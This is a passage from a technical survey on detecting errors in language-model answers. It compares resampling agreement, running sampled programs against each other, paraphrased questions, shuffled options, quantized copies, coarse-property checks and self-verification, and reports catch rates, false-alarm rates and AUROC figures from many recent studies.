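In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined agreement on a larger scale, using 265,000 samples that 53 students on a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each student wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions came from AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ding measured the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and whether that answer was right. An answer at temperature 0 would usually match the most common one, so this approximates a check on a separate fast answer.

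Agreement was positively but weakly correlated with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt type and question set (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59). The correlation was always higher on AIME than on GPQA, perhaps because wrong answers match each other less often on AIME.

On GPQA, the largest model gave the most consistent answers when asked the same question again, but it was no more accurate than the mid-sized one. The first three rows below give Ding's figures for direct answers to the same questions, and the last two are calculated from them.

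| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer right | 52% | 48% |
| At least 80% of samples agree | 62% | 77% |
| Share of these high-agreement answers that are wrong | 36% | 48% |
| Catch rate of an alarm below 80% agreement | 53% | 29% |
| False-alarm rate of the same alarm | 24% | 17% |

Almost half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong, and flagging only answers below this agreement threshold would miss about seven errors in ten. In a separate comparison, written reasoning lowered the corresponding share for mini from 39% to 28%. The students had not recorded which model versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. Both models answered 48% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions and mini on 63%.

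Many of these errors did not depend on the wording of the prompt. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran the question. The answer key may be wrong for some of those questions, which would make the model look worse than it is.

Ordinary resampling keeps lettered options in the same order every time, so samples can also agree on a letter because of its position. Ding tested this on 48 questions by drawing 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across the orders on only 56% of the questions, and mini's on 35%. Both models also chose option D on about 15% of the questions instead of the expected 25%, regardless of its content. Mini's accuracy dropped from 50% to 29% after shuffling and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though with so few questions these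 drops are uncertain.

Ding also ran a smaller test on three Claude models from Anthropic, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, but 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at this level of agreement was 20%, and the rank correlation was 0.74, higher than any in the main study. Resampling can therefore be much more informative for one model than for another from the same company.

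GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also shared errors. On 15 questions that both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as many as their general preferences among the answer letters would predict. This result isn't directly comparable with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, where matches are common because there are only three wrong options. Tan and colleagues counted all of the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the second model answered correctly.

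### Why samples agree on a wrong answer

Repeated samples might agree on a wrong answer simply because the model gives it a high probability on that question, even if each sample is drawn independently. The samples might also depend on one another. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, starting with the GPT-4.1 samples from Ding's audit.

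They took each batch of 50 samples whose most common answer was wrong, and used the other batches for that question to estimate the model's preferences among answers. They then simulated independent draws with those preferences and compared the agreement in the simulated wrong batches with that in the real ones. If average agreement were 70% in the simulated batches and 90% in the real ones, a fixed preference would account for 78% of the agreement (70/90).

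For the GPT-4.1 models, a fixed preference accounted for 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. Zhang and colleagues also collected new samples from five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, using one prompt format throughout. For these models, the fixed preference accounted for all of the agreement, with estimates of 100–106%. The excess over 100% comes from noise in the estimated preferences, and the researchers reproduced this excess in a simulation.

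The unexplained part for GPT-4.1 may come from how the samples were collected. Different students used different prompts, which could have shifted the model's preferences between batches. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary between batches, the simulated agreement on AIME exceeded the real agreement. They caution that they cannot use their data to separate the effects of the models and the sampling procedure, and they have not identified where the preferences come from.

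At least for the five open models, repeated samples behave much like independent draws, which fits Mouzouni's argument. Making the draws more independent would therefore not help catch the error. The second estimate has to come from a different probability distribution.

### Comparing sampled programs by what they do

The evidence for resampling is strongest where wrong answers can differ from one another in many ways. Semantic entropy detects inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, which is high for a method that needs no training. Agreement among samples can also save computation, even when it is a poor guide to correctness. In Ding's audit, stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus would have cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without changing how often the majority was wrong.

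Computer programs can differ from each other in far more ways than single numbers can. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) had 16 language models write ten programs for each task in two sets of short Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. They ran the programs on 1,000 automatically generated inputs per task and looked for different outputs on the same input. Averaged over the models, this comparison flagged 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model's programs made at least one error. It produced no false positives.

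A short proof rules out false positives. Let *E* be the probability that a randomly sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input. Two programs can differ on an input only if at least one of them is wrong, so the probability that they differ is at most *E* + *E*, or 2*E*. If a model makes no errors on a task, *E* is 0 and its programs never differ.

This guarantee applies to the task, not to any particular program. If nine programs are right and one is wrong, a difference between them correctly shows that the model makes errors on this task. But if the user received one of the nine right programs as the fast answer, the alarm would be false in the sense used here. Similarly, if the model answers 17 × 24 with 408 in one sample and 418 in another, it is certain that the model sometimes gets the product wrong, but the difference doesn't show which answer is right. The detection rate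 of about two-thirds is likewise a share of tasks, so the catch rate for a single program could be higher or lower.

The proof also assumes each input has exactly one right output. If the specification leaves some behavior open, as in Sion and April's study, two correct programs can differ. Where the assumption holds, running the programs avoids having to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. It also gives two wrong programs 1,000 chances to differ, whereas two answers to 17 × 24 have only one.

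More samples raised the detection rate, which for GPT-4o on MBPP was 40% with two programs, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. With ten programs, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the rate from 54% to 81%. Under the majority rule, extra samples made an alarm on 418 less likely, but here a single disagreement is enough to raise one. An answer that the model gives 70% of the time would therefore raise an alarm 83% of the time with five samples and more than 99% of the time with 15, whether it was right or wrong.

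The comparison still missed about a third of the tasks with errors. On MBPP, the programs gave a wrong output in an average of 30% of test runs across all tasks, and in 19% on the tasks where Valentin and colleagues found no differences. On HumanEval, the figures were 11% and 5%. On the missed tasks, the sampled programs made the same mistakes on the tested inputs, or differed too rarely for the comparison to detect.

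## Checking by rewording the question

Unlike resampling, a paraphrase check changes the wording of the question. A model writes several new versions. For 17 × 24, one version is "A shop has 24 boxes of 17 pens. How many pens is that?" The system discards any version whose meaning has changed, and the fast path answers the rest. As with resampling, the system can raise an alarm if any answer differs from the original, or only if the share of matching answers falls below a threshold.

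Smaller changes work the same way. The system can reorder the options of a multiple-choice question or ask a compressed copy of the model the original question.

### What another wording can change

Suppose the model gives 418 a probability of 90% when asked "17 × 24", but gives 408 a probability of 60% when asked the question about pens. Resampling the original question would return 418 about nine times in ten, while asking the question about pens once at temperature 0 would return 408. A paraphrase check can therefore catch an error that resampling usually repeats, if the error depends on the wording or, as in Ding's test with shuffled options, on the position of an answer.

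Many errors don't depend on how the question is worded. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will give that date however the question is phrased. If a model gets a calculation wrong because it mishandles a carried digit, it will probably make the same mistake when the calculation is reworded as a problem about boxes and pens.

Rewording a question can also make the check flag a correct answer. If a multiplication is reworded as a problem about counting pens, the model first has to recognise that it should multiply, so it may get the reworded problem wrong after getting the bare multiplication right.

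### How much error depends on the wording

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, used 1,000 problems with two possible answers each to measure this dependence. In one type of problem, the model has to say whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. For example, a woman throws a bowling ball, the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike, and the new fact is that the ball falls in the gutter first. Online workers wrote 7,782 usable rewordings, about eight per problem.

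The measure, *P*_C, is the chance that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If the model answers a share θ of a problem's wordings correctly, this chance is θ² + (1 − θ)², and *P*_C is its average over all problems.

Consider a model that is right on 80% of all wordings. It might get every wording of four problems in five right and every wording of the fifth wrong. *P*_C is then 1, and none of the errors depend on wording. Or it might get 80% of the wordings right on every problem. *P*_C is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the lowest value possible at this accuracy, and any of its errors could have gone the other way with a different phrasing. For models in between, Srikanth and colleagues calculate how much of the variance in correctness comes from wording. With *A* for accuracy,

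share due to wording = (1 − *P*_C) / (2*A*(1 − *A*))

For questions with two possible answers, *P*_C also gives the two rates of a check that uses one rewording. The answers differ only when exactly one of them is wrong, and if the original wording is no easier than the others, each is equally likely to be the wrong one. So

c = (1 − *P*_C) / (2(1 − *A*))

f = (1 − *P*_C) / (2*A*)

The share due to wording is the sum of these two rates, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the error correlation ρ between two wordings.

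RoBERTa, a small language model trained for these tasks, was the most accurate model in the study. Across the four sets of problems, its accuracy was 78–88% and its *P*_C was 0.86–0.92. By the formulas above, wording accounts for 37–45% of the variance in its correctness, and ρ is 0.55–0.63. A single rewording would catch 29–37% of the model's errors and raise a false alarm on 5–8% of its right answers, and half of all alarms would be true.

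These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they include an extreme case of consistency without accuracy. One of the weaker models, which looked only at words and short phrases, had a *P*_C of 1 on one set of problems but an accuracy of 52%, so rewording the questions would not have revealed any of its errors.

### Rewordings that change the question

*Finding the Cracks* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives five model-written rewordings of a simple problem: a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, so how many bolts does it take in total? The answer is 3. The model had instructions not to change any quantities, but two of its rewordings call for one and a half times as much white as blue, which makes the answer 5. Another calls for "slightly less than double", which has no exact answer. A model that made no mistakes on these three rewordings would still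 disagree with its own correct answer to the original problem.

A rewording that shifts the question's meaning can raise an alarm whether the fast answer is right or wrong, so such an alarm isn't evidence of an error. Even rare shifts can cause many false alarms when the system uses several rewordings. If one rewording in 20 shifts the meaning enough to change the answer, a system that uses five rewordings and raises an alarm on any disagreement would flag about 23% of right answers because of shifts alone (1 − 0.95⁵, assuming independent shifts). Requiring at least three of the five to disagree with the fast answer would reduce this to about 0.1%, but the check would then miss errors that only one or two rewordings reveal.

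Srikanth and colleagues considered filtering rewordings with models that test whether one sentence implies another, but found this too strict. "The man got a discount" and "The man saved 10% with a coupon" don't mean quite the same thing, but in the problem they come from, both lead to the same answer, which is enough for a check. One of the researchers therefore read every rewording in context. On a sample of 100, four people agreed well on which ones were acceptable, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). They rejected, for example, a version in which two men re-wax their skateboards instead of adjusting the wheels.

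For arithmetic, a program can do part of this work by comparing quantities. A version of the pen question needs a closer look if it is missing 24 or 17 and has no equivalent, such as "two dozen". To find out how many changes in meaning still go undetected, a team can run the check on questions with known answers and read the rewordings behind each false alarm. If the question has changed, the team needs better rewordings; otherwise, the model's answer is unstable.

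Rewordings can also stay too close to the original. On three of the four sets of problems, RoBERTa was more consistent across machine-written rewordings than across human ones, which differed more from the original in vocabulary and sentence structure. A paraphraser that changes little will cause fewer false alarms but will probably also reveal fewer errors.

### Rewording compared with asking again

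Shi and colleagues use rewordings to choose between several written solutions. They had Llama-3.1-8B continue partial solutions to GSM8K problems, once under the original question and once under each of five rewordings. More than 90% of the right answers matched the answer under at least one rewording, compared with about 30% of the wrong ones. An alarm raised only when none of the five rewordings gave the original answer would therefore catch about 70% of the wrong answers and flag fewer than 10% of the right ones. These rates are for answers with written reasoning, so they may not hold for fast answers. The continuations also shared the beginning of a solution, which probably made them agree more often than separate attempts would.

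Their results also allow a comparison with resampling at a similar number of calls. Resampling used a majority vote over 48 solutions to the original question, while rewording used a majority vote over 40 solutions, ten for each of four versions of the question.

| Accuracy of the majority answer | 48 samples, original wording | 40 samples, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.6% | 83.6% |
| GSM-Hard | 31.8% | 33.2% |
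| MATH500 | 37.8% | 40.6% |
| SVAMP | 85.1% | 87.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.8% | 61.6% |

Rewording did better on all five sets, by one to three percentage points. However, a method that makes the vote more accurate is not necessarily better at catching errors. The rewordings may also have been easier than the originals, because Shi and colleagues tuned the rewording instructions to increase the share of problems the model solved.

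In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared how well answers agreed within one prompt and across several. They wanted to stop a reasoning model as soon as its answer had settled. At regular intervals they paused Qwen3-8B and asked for its final answer, using four prompts that ranged from a strict order to a casual question. Only the wording of this request changed between prompts, while the problem and the reasoning so far stayed the same.

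| Condition for stopping | Problems stopped early | Stopped on a wrong answer (share of all problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, enough samples agree | 73.2% | 0.88% |
| Several prompts, one sample each, all agree | 70.5% | 0.92% |
| Several prompts, several samples each, most common answers agree | 76.8% | 0.46% |
| As above, and enough samples agree within each prompt | 62.1% | 0.12% |

Varied prompts with one sample each did no better than repeated samples from one prompt. Wrong stops fell by half only when each prompt also had several samples. With the usual settings of four prompts and 12 samples each, that takes 48 calls instead of 12, so the improvement may come partly from the extra calls. Requiring agreement both within and across prompts gave the fewest wrong stops, but it also accepted fewer answers. In this system the model keeps reasoning when an answer is rejected, so a false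 alarm uses only some extra tokens.

### Errors that persist through every change

Larger models also repeat errors across versions of a question. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They were studying automatic evaluation, where developers without an answer key often take agreement as a sign of correctness. They applied up to ten kinds of change to each question, including paraphrase, translation, reordered options, distracting text and a different reasoning prompt. One model wrote three variants for each kind of change, and another checked them and passed 98.8%.

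They scored the consistency of the answers to each question and its three variants from 0 to 1, and counted 0.8 or more as high. Pooled over all kinds of change, low consistency flagged 801 of 2,014 wrong answers and 1,577 of 21,156 right ones, so as an alarm it would have a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. Its precision would be 34%, because only 9% of the answers were wrong. Even an alarm on any difference at all would catch only about 42% of the errors. These rates are not for paraphrase alone, since one kind of change, negation, reverses the question and so changes the right answer.

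The model reportedly gave the same wrong answer to every variant in 78% of the high-consistency errors. The true share may be higher, because about 96% of these errors had the maximum consistency score, which should mean identical answers. The reported share was 100% for reordered options, 69% for paraphrases and 70% for different reasoning prompts. These percentages leave out the errors that low consistency flagged, so they don't show which kind of change catches more errors.

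The check did worst on FinQA, where models have to calculate a number from financial tables. It missed 271 of 327 errors, a catch rate of 17%. On the multiple-choice first-level exam for financial analysts, the catch rate was 52%. This is surprising, because two wrong answers have more ways to differ when they are numbers than when they are lettered options. The models may have used the same wrong figure or formula under every wording. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce this pattern.

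### Reordered options and compressed copies

Reordering the options takes little work and doesn't require a model to write anything, but it works only for multiple-choice questions. A compressed copy of the model can give a second answer to any question. Developers usually compress a model by rounding its weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that each takes up less memory. This *quantization* changes some answers, and people who run a model on their own computer may already have copies at several levels of precision.

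Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, compared the two methods on 8,398 multiple-choice questions, using the small models Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. An 8-bit copy of each model first answered every question in a single forward pass. The first method then ran a 6-bit copy on the same prompt, while the second ran the 8-bit copy again with every option moved by one position. The warning score for each method was 1 minus the probability that the second pass gave to the original answer. They compared these scores with the entropy of the first pass's probabilities over the options, which requires no extra pass.

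| AUROC | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own entropy | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Compressed copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Shifted options | 0.732 | 0.809 |
| Shifted options, yes-or-no disagreement only | 0.657 | 0.705 |
| Shifted options combined with the model's own confidence | 0.742 | 0.815 |

The compressed copy detected errors no better than the model's own entropy. Its signal largely duplicated entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.83 in the smaller model, compared with 0.47 for shifted options. Combining it with the model's confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.009 for the smaller model and 0.003 for the larger one. Stronger compression worked less well. A 3-bit copy of the smaller model changed 74% of the answers and was close to guessing, so its disagreement provided almost no information about the original answer.

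Shifting the options improved on entropy by 0.049 for the smaller model (95% confidence interval 0.031 to 0.067) and 0.042 for the larger one (0.028 to 0.056). The gain depended on using probabilities, since an alarm based only on whether the chosen option changed had a lower AUROC than entropy. A drop from 90% to 50% in the probability of the original answer is a warning, but a yes-or-no comparison misses it if that answer is still the most likely.

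Shifted options also helped where the smaller model seemed most certain. In the third of questions with the lowest entropy, 29.5% of its answers were still wrong. On these questions, the AUROC was 0.755 for shifted options, 0.673 for entropy and 0.658 for the compressed copy. On one question about developed countries, the model gave its wrong answer a probability of 97%. The compressed copy gave it 96%, but shifting the options lowered it to 29%. The method also produced false alarms. On an easy question about pouring milk over cereal, it lowered the probability of the right answer from 83% to 30%.

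Khan and T did not compare either method with resampling, but they did test whether the extra pass was worthwhile when a larger model was available. Qwen3-0.6B answered first, and Qwen3-1.7B answered the questions that looked most doubtful. Using shifted options to choose the most doubtful 20% gave an overall accuracy of 56.7%. With the same total compute, measured by weight data read from memory, the system could skip the extra pass and use entropy to send 51% of the questions to the larger model, which raised accuracy to 61.3%.

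## Checking by asking for the answer in another form

A paraphrase check rewords the question but asks for the same kind of answer. Output abstraction (not an established term) uses a rule, *g*, that turns any full answer into a coarser one. The check estimates the coarse answer without access to the fast answer. The system then applies *g* to the fast answer and raises an alarm if the two coarse answers differ.

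For 17 × 24, *g* might keep only the last digit. The system would ask the model for the last digit of the product and compare the reply with 8, the last digit of 418. The same idea works for answers in words. A system could check a city by asking for the country, or check the year of Darwin's birth by asking for the century. The century would expose an answer of 1709 but not 1819, which is in the correct century.

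### How many errors a coarse answer can expose

Let *r* be the share of wrong fast answers whose coarse form differs from that of the right answer. A check that always gets the coarse answer right raises an alarm on exactly those errors, so its catch rate is *r* and its false-alarm rate is 0. The choice of *g* therefore limits the catch rate, however good the checking model is.

A real check sometimes gets the coarse answer wrong. Suppose the coarse question has two possible answers, and the check gets it wrong with probability ε whether or not the fast answer is right. Then

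c = r(1 − ε) + (1 − r)ε

f = ε

The term (1 − *r*)ε covers lucky alarms, where the coarse form hides an error but the check flags it by making a mistake of its own. A check can exceed the ceiling only through these alarms, and the same kind of mistake causes false alarms on right answers.

### Coarse questions about 17 × 24

Only some coarse questions show that 418 is wrong. The table also includes another possible wrong answer, 480, which swaps the last two digits of 408.

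| Coarse question | 408 (right) | 418 | 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it between 300 and 500? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is it even? | yes | yes | yes |
| What is the last digit? | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Is it divisible by 4? | yes | no | yes |
| What is the remainder on division by 9? | 3 | 4 | 3 |

For 17 × 24, the wrong answer 418 passes checks of range, parity and last digit. It fails a check of the remainder after division by 9, but another wrong answer, 480, passes that check. This remainder is easy to find by hand because a number and the sum of its digits have the same remainder. The factors 17 and 24 leave remainders of 8 and 6, and 8 × 6 = 48 leaves 3, so the correct product must also leave 3.

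A wrong answer passes a check of its remainder after division by *m* exactly when the error is a multiple of *m*. The answer 418 is off by 10, which is divisible by 2, 5 and 10 but not by 4 or 9. The answer 480 is off by 72, which is divisible by 4 and 9 but not by 10. Checking both the last digit and the remainder after division by 9 would miss only errors that are multiples of 90.

If errors were spread evenly over the *m* possible remainders, one in *m* would pass the check. A parity check could then catch at most 50% of errors, and a check of the remainder after division by 9 could catch at most about 89%.

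### The errors that models actually make

A model's wrong answers can be too close to the right one for a rough range to catch. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) had five small models directly complete 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. With an average that low, at most 5.5% of the errors can fall outside a range extending 20% either side of the right product, so the range would miss the rest.

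A parity check would do little better on this model. When Qwen3.5-2B got the last digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity 89.8% of the time, so even a perfect parity check would catch only about a tenth of these errors. It would catch none of the errors in which the last digit is right.

The tens digit followed a similar pattern. When it was wrong, it kept the right parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Typical errors for 408 would be 428 or 448 rather than 418. If the last digit is right and the tens digit keeps its parity, the remainder on division by 4 doesn't change, so the divisibility question that exposes 418 would miss most of these errors. Asking for the remainder on division by 9 would expose any error confined to the tens digit, unless the model had swapped a 0 and a 9.

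Bolton and colleagues found no such pattern in Llama-3.2-3B or Gemma-4-E2B, whose wrong tens digits had the correct parity about as often as chance predicts. The maximum benefit of a coarse question therefore depends on the model as well as the question.

Adding long numbers produces other kinds of error. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had several large models from 2024 and 2025 add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits each. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were carrying mistakes in columns that added up to 9 or 10. Most of the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from misalignment, in which the model adds one number as if it were shifted by a few places.

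A single carrying error changes the sum by a power of ten. This always changes the remainder after division by 9, so a correctly done remainder check would catch it. The check would miss a misalignment with no other errors, because shifting a number by whole places leaves that remainder unchanged. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006, and both leave a remainder of 6. A range check would easily catch this error, because the wrong answer is more than eight times the correct one. In practice, models often make further mistakes after misaligning the numbers, so the remainder would sometimes change anyway.

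### Whether the coarse question is easier

Checking a coarser form of the answer misses more errors. It should also raise fewer false alarms, but only if the model is more accurate on the coarse question than on the full one. The table uses the formulas above and assumes that 200 of 1,000 fast answers are wrong. Its first row repeats the earlier example of a full-answer check whose errors are mostly separate from the fast path's.

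| Check | Ceiling *r* | Error rate on right fast answers | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 100% | 16% | 82% | 16% | 56% |
| Yes-or-no property, easier for the model | 60% | 5% | 59% | 5% | 75% |
| Very coarse property, easier still | 10% | 1% | 11% | 1% | 73% |
| Yes-or-no property, no easier for the model | 60% | 16% | 57% | 16% | 47% |

In the last row, the coarser question loses catches and saves no false alarms.

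A coarse question is not necessarily easier. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the models trained in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* rarely got it wrong. But Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that Llama 2-13B, without that training, gave the correct last digit of products of two five-digit numbers an average probability of only 0.13, compared with 0.86 for the correct first digit. They read these digits from the full answer, so the model might do better or worse if asked for the last digit alone.

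*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It probed the internal states of a small Llama model trained on addition. The probes could recover the last digit of each number being added, but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. A model can therefore represent the inputs to a coarse answer without having worked out the answer itself.

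When a coarse question is easy, the model may already get that part of its fast answer right. If a model reliably gets the last digit of a product right, its wrong answers will also end in the right digit, so asking for that digit won't reveal the errors. The useful questions are about a property that the model can estimate well when asked for it alone but often gets wrong in its full answers.

The model also has to estimate the property independently. If asked for the remainder when 17 × 24 is divided by 9, it might multiply first, get 418 again and report a remainder of 4. This matches the fast answer, so the check misses the error. A short program could compute the remainder correctly, but it could also compute the product itself. Output abstraction is most useful when the property is easier to establish than the answer. For instance, a program can test whether a proposed timetable has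 clashes even if finding a good timetable is hard.

*AutoPyVerifier* (2026) uses small programs to test properties of a model's output. Some check its format, and others check internal consistency, such as whether an answer agrees with its explanation. These tests need no second estimate, but a well-formed, consistent answer can still be wrong.

A team can measure the ceiling without calling the model again by taking questions with known answers and applying *g* to each wrong fast answer and to the corresponding right one. The ceiling is the share of these pairs in which the two results differ. If only 10% differ, the check isn't worth building. If the ceiling is high enough, the team can ask the model the coarse questions and measure how often it gets them wrong.

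### Other changes of form

Some changes of form do not make the answer coarser. Most of these also change, at least somewhat, how the model reaches the answer.

| Change of form | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a proposed answer | Is 17 × 24 equal to 418? | The model has the fast answer in front of it and judges it instead of producing its own |
| Reversing the question | Is 17 × 24 more than 410? Is 410 more than 17 × 24? | Very little: the comparison is the same, but the right answer flips |
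| Offering options | Is 17 × 24 equal to 398, 408, 418 or 428? | The model selects an answer instead of producing one |
| Using frequencies for percentages | 90 people in 1,080, or 8.3% | The calculation may need fewer steps |
| Running a program | Write a program that prints 17 × 24 | An interpreter does the arithmetic |

Offering options can reveal an error that a free answer cannot, because the model may reject 418 once it has 408 to compare it with. But if the options leave out 408, the model has to choose a wrong answer unless "none of the above" is available.

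### Asking the model to judge its own answer

When Gemma reviewed its own answers in the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, it caught 32% of its wrong answers and mistakenly flagged 2% of its correct ones. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether such *self-verification* is worth an extra call when the model's own probabilities are available.

Phalod tested five open models with up to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each model chose the option whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. The system then showed it that answer, asked whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "true" to measure the model's confidence.

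The baselines were two measures of the model's confidence in its answer, neither of which needs an extra call. One scores the options by their average log-probability per token, and the other by the sum over the tokens.

| AUROC | Average | Sum | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| ARC-Challenge, Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| ARC-Challenge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
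| TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

This experiment measures error detection directly, and the results vary widely. For Qwen-7B, self-verification was much better than either free measure on ARC-Challenge but worse than the sum on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama's score of 0.363 means it tended to give a higher probability of "true" to its wrong answers than to its right ones. The comparison with the sum is not exact, because summing sometimes selects a different option and Phalod judged each measure on the answers selected by that measure.

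Phalod also reports how many errors remain after the system sets aside the least confident answers. Those figures imply that flagging the least confident half of Qwen-7B's answers on ARC-Challenge would catch about 85% of the errors and flag 27% of the right answers. On TruthfulQA, flagging half would catch about 63% of the errors and flag 39% of the right answers.

One possible explanation is that a model that believes a misconception will also endorse it when asked to judge. Phalod suggests something similar but notes that the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. Changing the wording of the request also raised the smaller Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. All of these results come from small models choosing among fixed options, so they don't show how well a large current model would judge a free-form answer.

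### Agreement between a model as author and as judge

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had a model produce something with a given property, then asked the same model whether its output had that property. For instance, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had to answer the rewritten question. This resembles checking an answer by asking for it in another form, but it doesn't measure error detection.

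They ran 3,951 such tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts, and corrected the scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. When a model had to give a valid example of a concept and later confirm it, average agreement was 0.89.

When a model gives an example of a concept and then judges it, a disagreement doesn't show whether the example or the judgment was wrong. A model that misunderstands the concept can also give a bad example and then approve it.

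Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that more consistent models repeated physician-confirmed medical mistakes more often, even after an adjustment for accuracy on medical exam questions (p = 0.036). Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict how often the model made mistakes involving that concept (p = 0.66).

A check has to distinguish one model's right answers from its wrong ones, so the second result matters more here. It provides no evidence that this kind of consistency would help catch errors, but it doesn't rule that out, because the consistency tests and the medical mistakes came from different tasks and nobody compared agreement with correctness answer by answer.

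### Questions whose answer must flip

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". They removed pairs where the same answer to both questions could make sense. In each of the remaining 4,834 pairs, the right answer was yes to one question and no to the other.

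Each model answered every question ten times, writing out its reasoning first. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched the model's general tendency to say yes or no to questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini met these conditions on 13.49% of the pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04% (two pairs).

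In one pair of questions, the first was whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second was whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, but incorrectly answered no to the second in 126 of 200. If a system asked each question once, the two answers would contradict each other about 63% of the time.

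A reversed question raises an alarm when both answers are yes or both are no. Exactly one of them is then wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. If the fast question is equally likely to be either member of the pair, half of the alarms will be false, because the fast answer was right. The check also misses every error that affects both questions. For example, a model with the wrong release date for a film can wrongly say that the film came out before another one and then wrongly deny that the other came out first, so its answers are consistent.

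The study therefore measures inconsistency, not how often the check catches errors or raises false alarms. Its strict conditions also exclude many milder contradictions that a working system would flag. Reversing the question is best at exposing a habit of saying yes or no, which repeating the same question would not reveal. The answers in this study followed written reasoning, so direct answers might contradict each other more or less often.

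### One estimate in several forms

An estimate such as a probability can be wrong by any amount, so a check needs a threshold for how far apart two estimates may be before it flags a possible error. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measured how the requested form affects the error. Four models worked on problems with known numerical answers. Some problems required updating a probability from new evidence, and others required averaging the success rates of two groups, which the question sometimes described as failure rates. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

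| Form of the request | Updating a probability | Averaging two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| One estimate after written arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several candidate estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several candidates, each with a weight | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for several candidates increased the error on the updating problems and greatly reduced it on the averaging problems. Asking for weights as well increased the error on both. When Jhang took the candidates from the weighted request and averaged them equally, the error changed by less than 0.1 points, so the request for weights had increased the error by changing the candidates themselves.

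In another experiment, the models' average error rose by about 7 to 12 percentage points when they gave probabilities on a scale from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100. A second estimate on an unusual scale would disagree with the fast answer more often, but much of that disagreement would come from the scale.

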